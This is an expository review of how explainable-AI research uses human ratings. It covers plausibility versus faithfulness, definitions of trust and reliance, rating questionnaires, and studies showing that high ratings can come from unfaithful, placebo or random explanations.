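# Evaluating AI explanations with human raters, and how trust in institutions carries over to their models

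## Explanations, trust and reliance: the terms

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Researchers in the field often judge an explanation by asking people to score it for qualities such as clarity, satisfaction or helpfulness. This score is called an explanation rating. It records a person's opinion, which may not reflect whether the explanation helps that person tell right outputs from wrong ones, and which may be influenced by the reputation of whoever built the system.

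Merlin is a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a well-known bird research centre. Users upload a photo or sound recording and get a list of matching species, with reference photos and sounds. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) presented mock-ups of the app that added reasons for each identification. If a user of that version accepts "Evening Grosbeak", an observer can't tell from that alone whether the user did so because the answer fits the bird on the feeder, because the explanation was persuasive, or because Cornell's name is on the app.

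### Forms of explanation

A heatmap colours the regions of the photograph that contributed most to the output. The equivalent for text highlights words. A prototype explanation draws boxes around parts of the user's photograph, such as the bill or the wing, and pairs each with a similar part of a training photograph. Kim and colleagues also mocked up two related kinds of explanation, one showing whole training photographs that resemble the user's and the other listing named features that count for or against the species.

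Other explanations come as prose. A post-hoc explanation comes after the output, from a separate method or a further request to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a design in which a second component, the generator, learns from example explanations to write a justification for the main model's decision. A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. It can influence the answer because it comes first, but the order alone does not show that it did.

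Most heatmap methods are post-hoc too. Prototype explanations usually come from models designed to be interpretable from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that such models' explanations are accurate. For example, researchers treated attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words over others, as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on that view.

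### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Explanations from the generator just described can be plausible without being faithful, because it was trained to produce text that sounds like an explanation, and nothing in its training ties that text to the main model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

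A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Suppose that a bird model has learned to recognise a species by the kind of feeder it visits. An accurate heatmap would highlight the feeder instead of the bird. Few people would find that a convincing reason, and they would be right to doubt the model. Merlin users told Kim and colleagues that a heatmap pointing to an artifact would make them more sceptical. The explanation's low plausibility is useful information, which a developer who chose explanation methods by their ratings would tend to discard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue on similar grounds, since an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was correct.

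Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, even when researchers ask them to. Someone who knew the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one, so human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap for text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

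Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model directly. In an erasure test, a researcher deletes the words that the explanation marks as most important and checks whether the output changes. Deleting the least important words should leave the output unchanged. These tests rely on assumptions, such as that each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the model, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which covers highlights, written explanations and chains of thought, the available tests still rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions across tasks and models.

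### Trust and its neighbours

Most definitions of trust in AI derive from two older works. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters to the truster, even if the truster cannot monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people who work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it.

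The definitions differ slightly on where trust sits between thinking and acting. Lee and See describe a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and they treat trust as an attitude because intentions and behaviour have other causes too. A pilot may trust the autopilot but still fly by hand because switching it on would take too long. Mayer and colleagues similarly separate trust from action, arguing that a person acts on trust only when the level of trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation. A birder might accept Merlin's answer for a holiday diary but refuse it for a survey of an endangered species, even if their trust in Merlin stays the same.

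Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, draw on both works to keep four terms apart. The examples below are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | With the bird app |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | A judgement of the system's ability, integrity and benevolence | "It gets most birds right and its makers are honest" |
| Trust | An attitude of positive expectation when something is at stake | Expecting a correct answer, knowing that a wrong one would spoil a survey |
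| Confidence | A positive expectation with nothing at stake | Expecting a correct answer on a practice photograph |
| Reliance | The observable act of following or accepting an output | Entering the app's species in the survey |

Mayer and colleagues divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence within a particular domain, integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. A senior colleague may be highly competent and have a spotless record, yet feel no attachment to a junior one, who would then be unwise to confide a mistake. Lee and See adapt the scheme to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built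 it).

A user can learn something about a system's performance by watching it. Process and purpose are harder to see, so users can turn to the maker's reputation. The Merlin users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed judged the app's integrity by Cornell's reputation. Both older models allow for this. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on trust before any direct contact. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have third-party reports but no experience of their own. They also treat ability as specific to a domain. A laboratory's standing in ornithology is therefore at best indirect evidence of its ability in image recognition.

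Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because genuine trust requires a trustee that has motives, such as goodwill, or can respond to commitments. Mayer and colleagues made a similar distinction about nature, saying that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, answer that even if the philosophers are right, people treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That answer is enough for research on users' attitudes, which studies how people treat machines and does not need to settle whether machines deserve trust.

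### Questionnaires and stakes

Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure it, while reliance should be measured by observing behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) makes this distinction explicit. Mayer and colleagues also recommended a survey that measures willingness to be vulnerable, but whether a survey does so depends on the situation the respondent has in mind. A paid volunteer who scores a bird app from one to seven, and who will never see the bird or suffer from a mistake, is not vulnerable, so under Kim and colleagues' definitions the score measures confidence rather than trust.

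In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that trust requires the user to see a bad outcome as possible, care about avoiding it, and depend on the system to some degree, which someone who already knows the answer does not. They found only two or three datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, with tasks that would take a person more than a few minutes of reading and could do harm if the answer were wrong. One of these tasks is to identify what a scientific article reports about the effect of a medical intervention. They acknowledged that the cut-offs were rough, but much explanation research used material for which trust is hardly an issue.

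Even a well-designed trust questionnaire does not measure reliance. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that a person may rely on a system with little or no trust in it, perhaps because there is no alternative. Everett and colleagues describe gaps between trust and reliance in both directions. Some people report trusting a system but do not use it. In a cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

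Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They reviewed research published up to 2025 and concluded that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Counting how often users agree with the system does not show this either, because a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without exercising any judgement. That user lacks discrimination, the ability to accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

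### Calibrated, credulous and warranted trust

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task. Credulous trust exceeds the system's reliability or does not respond to evidence about it. Lee and See, who give the classic account of calibrated trust, argue that large differences in capability should also produce correspondingly large differences in trust (resolution), and that trust should attach to particular functions and moments (specificity).

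For example, suppose a bird app correctly identifies 95 of every 100 garden birds and 55 of every 100 small brown ones, and a user photographs equal numbers of each. A user who expects 75 correct answers in 100 for either kind is right about the app's average, but that expectation is far too high for the brown birds and too low for the garden birds. It also doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

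Jacovi and colleagues include the same idea in their definition of trusting a model to be correct. They imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern lets the user anticipate which outputs are right, even though the model is no more accurate than before. They also insist on stating what the user trusts the model to do, which they call a contract. A model can fulfill a contract to predict correctly while breaking one to treat different groups equally.

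Their main contribution is to distinguish kinds of trust by their cause. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. For example, users may trust an AI system because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this trust will often turn out well. But it is unwarranted, because users would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much. Trust can therefore be at the right level by luck and still be unwarranted. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure users' trust, change the model's real quality by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

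A respected name is harder to assess as a reason for trust than a polished screen. Jacovi and colleagues compare two ways a doctor can earn a patient's trust. One doctor cites respectable studies, so the patient can follow the reasoning. The other has a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a prestigious institute with rigorous examinations. Jacovi and colleagues accept such a record or degree as grounds for trust, provided the evaluation behind it is trustworthy. A laboratory's name could justify trust in the same way if the laboratory tests its models on the sort of task the user has and holds back those that fail. If it doesn't, trusting the name is closer to trusting a polished screen. If an experimenter secretly put a worse model under the same name, a user who relied only on the name would trust it just as much, at least until the errors began to show.

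On this account, an explanation succeeds when it raises trust in a good model or lowers trust in a bad one. A study that counts only increases in trust as success leaves out the second case.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted ways of testing explanations by who takes part and what they do.

The most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. Researchers measure success at the task, and a useful baseline is how much explanations written by people would have helped. Such studies take a lot of time and expert labour.

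Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what change to the input would alter the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

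Explanation ratings usually belong to the human-grounded level, as does asking people to choose between two explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as a quantified version of a basic face-validity test. Other tasks at that level have right answers, so experimenters can mark each reply, which they can't do with a satisfaction score. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues gave participants a set of rules about an imaginary alien's food preferences, a situation and a list of recommended ingredients, and asked whether the recommendation fitted the rules. Longer rule sets and newly defined concepts slowed participants considerably, while repeated terms slowed them much less. The researchers chose this narrow task partly because trust is harder to study. They noted that it may be possible to manipulate people's trust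 separately from the accuracy of the predictions.

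## How people are asked to rate explanations

Most researchers who propose a new way of explaining AI outputs never test it on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read those and found a study with human participants in 128, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because they did not read the other 18,001 papers, some of which may describe a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. In an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five included a study with human participants, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence.

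Asking people to rate explanations is one of the simpler kinds of user study, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a team has added written reasons to a bird identification app and wants to know whether the reasons are any good.

### Choosing the claim and the raters

The team first needs a claim that the results could contradict, and "our explanations are good" is too vague. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) lists nine possible aims for explanations, including satisfying users, persuading them to act, helping them make good decisions and exposing the system's faults. An explanation that persuades birders to accept every identification would be poor at exposing mistakes, so the team has to choose which aim to test. It should then pre-register the study by recording the hypotheses and planned analysis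 before collecting any data. Otherwise it could measure ten qualities and report only the one where its explanations did best.

A study's measurements have to match its claim. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from the second half of the 2010s. Fifteen measured whether participants found the model trustworthy. Seventeen included explanations, but only three of those measured whether participants found the explanation trustworthy. Trust in a model and trust in its explanations can easily differ. For example, birders might trust an app because it is usually right and still think its reasons worthless.

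The raters should resemble the people who will use the system. Suh and colleagues found that many studies used college students as raters, although the explanations were often meant for specialists such as pilots or doctors. Other studies relied on two or three experts, and 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many also did not report whether the raters knew the researchers, which matters because colleagues may give more favorable ratings. Online recruitment brings in more people, but some click through without reading, so researchers usually include a few attention checks and exclude anyone who fails them.

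A good result with one group may not hold for another. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, give the example of a heatmap over text, which may suit a developer but require a lot of effort from an ordinary user. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral therefore recommend teaching participants how to read the explanations before they rate them. Without this training, a low score might only mean that the raters were unfamiliar with heatmaps.

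### Choosing explanations, questions and comparisons

Showing raters a random sample of what the app produces, mistakes included, is much more informative than showing them the team's six favourite explanations, because those scores would describe only those six. In a study of question-answering systems, Schuff and colleagues gave each participant 25 questions from a pool of 100, which covered a wide range of cases without tiring anyone out.

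Vague questions are another common fault. Suh and colleagues found many studies whose main question amounted to "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which leaves each rater to decide what "explainable" means. Most researchers prefer a Likert item, a statement that raters agree or disagree with on a scale of about five steps. Schuff and colleagues, for example, used the item "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." Raters can interpret even a specific statement like this differently. One participant in that study said they assumed every answer was wrong until the system proved it right. Someone who assumed the opposite could score the same explanation quite differently.

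An average of 4.1 out of 5 means little without something to compare it with. The bird team could compare its reasons with no explanation, an established method, reasons written by an ornithologist, or a placebo, which is a sentence that has the form of a reason but contains no information. Sperrle and colleagues point to a 2019 experiment in which participants trusted a system about equally with real and placebo explanations. Without a placebo, researchers may credit the content of an explanation with an effect that any explanation would have had. The comparison also has to be fair. Suh and colleagues saw papers that compared the researchers' method with an alternative that had grammatical errors or obvious logical flaws. Raters should also not know who made each explanation, because a provider's name can change the scores.

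The team must also decide whether each rater sees every version. Schuff and colleagues showed each participant only one system, so that seeing one system could not affect the ratings of another. But each system's score then depends on who happened to rate it. With only five raters per system, one person who scores everything a point too high raises the average by 0.2. If everyone rates every version, generous and harsh raters affect all versions alike, but the order of the versions then needs to vary from person to person.

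### A worked example of disagreement

Suppose eight birders score two explanations, A and B, for clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows two possible results, using invented numbers.

| Invented scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided panel, A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Divided panel, B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
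| Agreeing panel, A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Agreeing panel, B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

A leads by half a point in both panels. In the divided panel, four birders prefer A and four prefer B. A is ahead there only because its supporters feel more strongly, and without rater 1 its lead would shrink to 0.14. In the agreeing panel, four birders prefer A, four score the two equally and nobody prefers B.

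The two panels have different margins of error. Subtracting each birder's score for B from their score for A gives eight results per panel. The standard deviation of these results, which measures how widely they spread, is 1.69 for the divided panel and 0.53 for the agreeing one. Dividing by the square root of eight and multiplying by 2.36, the usual factor for 95% confidence with eight raters, gives margins of 1.41 and 0.45. The agreeing panel's scores therefore suggest a true lead for A of between 0.05 and 0.95. The divided panel's range runs from −0.91 to 1.91, so B could be clearer by almost a point.

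More raters would narrow the margin. More explanations per rater would help less, because eight birders who each rate 25 explanations produce 200 scores but still apply only eight people's standards. And if birders are split, even a precise average will hide it. The team would learn more by finding out what divides them, since perhaps beginners prefer A and experienced birders prefer B.

### The main questionnaires

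A team that writes its own questions can't compare its results with anyone else's, so many researchers use a published questionnaire. These are four of the best known.

| Questionnaire | Who answers | Scoring | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Goodness Checklist | Independent experts | 7 items, yes or no | "The explanation lets me know how trustworthy the [tool] is" |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Users, after working with the system | 8 items, each 1 to 5 | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail" |
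| System Causability Scale | Users | 10 items, each 1 to 5; the sum divided by 50 | "I could change the level of detail on demand" |
| Trust between People and Automation | Users | 12 items, each 1 to 7 | "I am wary of the system" |

The checklist and the satisfaction scale both come from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Their items are very similar, but they serve different purposes. Experts who did not build the system use the checklist to judge an explanation on its own, before any user sees it. The satisfaction scale measures how well users feel they understand the system after working with it. An explanation can do well on the checklist and still score poorly on the satisfaction scale, for instance if it is clear and complete about something users don't need to know. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, an online guide to the checklist, says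 there is a lack of data on the checklist's reliability.

To develop the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners at a research meeting whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was also the only item for which agreement counted against the explanation, so a rater who agrees with all eight remaining items out of politeness or boredom gives a high score.

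Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers rated the good versions higher on average, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but eight people's scores are weak evidence for that. The test also provides little evidence about the harder cases that researchers usually face, in which two competent explanations differ slightly.

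Holzinger, Carrington and Müller modelled the System Causability Scale on a popular ten-item questionnaire about software usability (*Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, 2019). "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives a person causal understanding. Several items are about the interface, such as whether the explanations arrived promptly, so a poor interface can lower a good explanation's score. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues class the scale as a measure of user satisfaction, not of how deeply an explanation supports reasoning (*Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, 2023).

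The scores are easy to misread because the lowest possible score is 0.2, given by someone who strongly disagrees with all ten items. Someone who is neutral throughout gives 0.6. In Holzinger and colleagues' example, one doctor used the scale to rate a standard calculator for heart disease risk, and the ratings added up to 43 out of 50, or 0.86. They warn that the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the other steps, which would make it questionable to add up the answers, as their formula does.

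Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, note that the causability scale had been validated only in one small medical pilot. Researchers later prepared an Italian version, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025). A panel of experts rejected the item on whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, and the researchers reworded three others. Wijekoon and colleagues also object that most existing questionnaires suit a single explanation, whereas users increasingly ask follow-up questions. Their scale covers a whole exchange, including what the user learned and how good the interaction was.

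### Do trust questionnaires measure trust?

The Trust between People and Automation scale dates from 2000 and is by far the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Of its twelve items, seven express trust and five express distrust. Its creators believed that distrust was the opposite of trust, so researchers often reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all twelve into one score.

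*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. The bad chatbot output the claim that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video.

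The data did not support combining the twelve answers into a single score. If all twelve reflected one attitude, they should rise and fall together in a particular pattern, and the data missed that pattern on every measure of fit. A model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted much better, although it still missed one of the three thresholds that Scharowski and colleagues used. The two scores were strongly but not perfectly negatively correlated (−0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original research). Both scores varied with the chatbot's performance. Average trust was 4.6 out of 7 when it performed well and 2.0 when it performed badly, while average distrust rose from 2.3 to 4.8.

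A single score can hide important differences between people. A newcomer with no opinion of a chatbot might answer "not at all" to all twelve items, which averages 3.5 after the distrust items are reversed. An experienced user who strongly trusts the chatbot to write poems and strongly distrusts its references might answer "extremely" to everything and get 4.5. Both appear to trust the chatbot moderately, but the second user knows it well and may have calibrated trust.

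Scharowski and colleagues concede that the two-part structure could partly be an artefact, because people tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject. They think theories of trust favour a real distinction, but they do not regard the matter as settled. They recommend reporting the two scores separately. Although the questionnaire separates a competent chatbot from one that says the sky is brown, it may not detect the smaller difference between two competent chatbots with different explanations.

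### Scoring one at a time and ranking side by side

Raters can rank explanations instead of scoring each one. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) used both methods with the same people and got very different results. The 99 participants were asked to imagine being a news reporter who uses an AI assistant to choose headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assistant's responses in eleven styles. Some gave only a headline, some added reasons before or after it, and some gave reasons that the researchers had told the model to make up.

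Participants first scored each response on its own, including how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant." The style of the response made no significant difference, and average trust was close to 4 out of 5 for every style, even those with false reasons. When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they showed clear preferences. They ranked responses with reasons above one without, and honest reasons above false ones.

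Ranking picks up small preferences because it doesn't allow ties. If nearly all raters find one response very slightly better than another, it will win by a wide margin, even if they would all have scored both at 4. But a ranking doesn't show how large the preference is or whether any of the responses deserves trust, since even the top-ranked explanation may be poor.

The gain from explanations may also be partly due to what Sharma and colleagues compared them with. The response without reasons opened by claiming that the model had thought carefully about its answer, and some participants said that such claims made them trust a response less. The gain might have been smaller against a response that gave only the answer.

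Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so Sharma and colleagues expect users' reactions to resemble the separate scores. A company that uses side-by-side rankings to choose a style of explanation may therefore find that the style makes no difference to its customers' trust. The result for false reasons is more worrying, because participants marked them down when an honest version was there for comparison, and a user with a single answer has no such version. The study measured stated trust in an imaginary job with nothing at stake, and people might read more carefully if a bad headline had consequences for them. Still, participants scored eleven responses in a row and could have compared them from memory, but their scores showed no sign that they did.

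### Which qualities go with satisfaction?

An overall satisfaction score does not show what people liked about an explanation. In 2024, to find out, a group at the University of Tartu built a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactual explanations on eight qualities. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. One of the 30 concerns a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week for below-average pay. According to the explanation, she would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

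The eight qualities were overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability. "Trust" meant only the belief that the suggested change would bring about the promised result. The researchers altered some explanations to get a wide spread of quality. This helps in studying how the qualities relate, but it also means the average scores don't represent typical counterfactuals.

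In the follow-up, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) removed ten people who had failed several quality checks and predicted satisfaction from the other seven ratings. Those ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. An extra point on either predicted about 0.36 of a point more satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same, compared with 0.17 for completeness and almost nothing for fairness. Without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation.

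The ratings don't show that developers can raise satisfaction by improving feasibility alone. The same people gave all eight ratings, and scores for five of the qualities tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that raters formed a general impression and scored most qualities to match. Fairness, for example, added almost nothing to the prediction, yet every explanation that scored low on fairness also scored low on satisfaction. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one quality at a time and see whether satisfaction changed too.

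Raters also disagreed a good deal. Some gave high scores to nearly everything, and others gave low ones. Domnich and colleagues report that these groups differed in medical background and in experience with machine learning, but the evidence is weak because they tested six characteristics and neither difference would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

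### Automatic scores as a substitute

Rating the 30 counterfactuals took people 42 minutes on average. Automatic scoring takes far less work, and researchers on language systems mostly rely on it. Schuff and colleagues tested how well automatic scores substitute for human ratings, using the public leaderboard HotpotQA. Each system receives a question with text from ten Wikipedia articles, and must give the answer and pick out the sentences that support it. Those sentences serve as the explanation. The automatic score measures how closely the answer and the chosen sentences match those selected by human annotators.

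In one of their examples, a system was asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. It gave the right answer and chose two sentences to explain it. One correctly named the desert, but the other was about the size of the town, and the system left out the sentence that stated the desert's area. The explanation scored 0.5 because it included one of the two correct sentences and one wrong one. It would have scored the same if the system had included the sentence with the area instead of the one naming the desert, although a user could then have seen where the number came from.

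Schuff and colleagues collected ratings from 75 crowdworkers on ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. They ranked the systems by human ratings and by automatic scores, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Most correlations were below 0.5. Automatic scores for the answers correlated fairly well with people's judgements of correctness, but no automatic score for the explanations corresponded to any particular human rating. Earlier research on written explanations had similar results. In one study Schuff and colleagues cite, the best of eleven automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

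Scores may also match human ratings less closely as developers compete to raise them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. When Schuff and colleagues grouped the real systems by submission date, the leaderboard's main score had a moderately positive correlation with human ratings among earlier systems, but a low or even negative one among later systems. With only ten systems and five raters for each, that decline could easily be chance. Schuff and colleagues recommend that researchers keep collecting human ratings and stop ranking systems by a single number.

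## What high ratings do and do not show

A highly rated explanation may not help people use the system well. Developers who collect ratings usually want to know whether it will, and they often take a high score as a sign that it will. But ratings measure plausibility, so an unfaithful explanation can score well. Raters may also respond to surface features, such as an explanation's length or whether it gives a reason at all. And they study the explanation because a researcher has asked them to, while someone using the system to identify a bird may barely glance at it.

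### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether ratings predict performance. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. Its explanations either showed four photographs of meals that it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The lists were sometimes wrong, and one named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

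In the first experiment, 183 people did a simplified task, or proxy task. The researchers told them the true fat content and asked what the AI would decide, so they had to study the explanation to answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations they could ignore, and the rest saw the recommendation alone or worked without the AI. Everyone who saw explanations used both kinds, one in each half of the session.

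| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| **Making one's own decision** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

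People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. A team that relied on ratings from the simplified task would have chosen the photographs, which users would have liked less when making real decisions. If the team had collected ratings during real decisions instead, it would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The team could not have seen this problem in average accuracy, which was nearly the same for both. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the figures in the table give about 74% correct overall with the photographs and 73% with the lists.

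Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants in the simplified task had to work through the explanations, so they preferred the photographs, which they found less demanding than the ingredient lists. People making their own decisions could skip the lists and accept the recommendation. They may also have taken a more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. The experiments did not test this account directly, but a small follow-up offers some support. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the simplified task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

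The differences in trust were at most about a quarter of a point, and each participant saw only a few wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Heatmaps that pointed at the wall

Even explanations with obvious faults can get respectable scores. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces. Most participants also saw a model's guess, and some saw a heatmap with it. The guesses always came from the same fairly good model, but the heatmaps varied:

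- Strong heatmaps came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face.
- Spurious heatmaps came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. These often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- Random heatmaps highlighted an area near the edge of the picture and had no connection with either model.

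Participants later rated the explanations out of 7. The strong heatmaps averaged 5.37, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. The order is right, but a developer who had tested only the random heatmaps might have taken 4.71 for mild approval. The ratings are also harder to interpret because one question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A patch of colour on the wall behind someone's head could be easy to understand without being reasonable.

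The faulty heatmaps did not significantly lower trust either. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's, which is really a measure of reliance. Some participants noticed the faults. One described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the AI had done badly at finding the face, but said "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Relying on the guesses was sensible, since they came from the better model. But the faulty heatmaps also had no significant effect when the model's guess for a photograph was poor and more doubt would have helped.

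The heatmaps made little difference to accuracy. People were off by 10.0 years on average when they guessed alone and by 8.4 years when they saw the model's guess. The average error was 8.0 years when a strong heatmap was added and 8.7 years when a random one was. Neither differed significantly from the error with the model's guess alone. But moderate effects are still possible. Within the study's margin of error, random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses almost a year and a half further from the model's.

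### Explanations with nothing in them

The idea of a placebo (or "placebic") explanation comes from social psychology, where researchers found that people are more likely to agree to a request with a justification, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They divided 30 people into three groups, who used a prototype nutrition recommender with no explanations, placebic explanations or real ones. Placebic and real explanations led to similar levels of reported trust, but with about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

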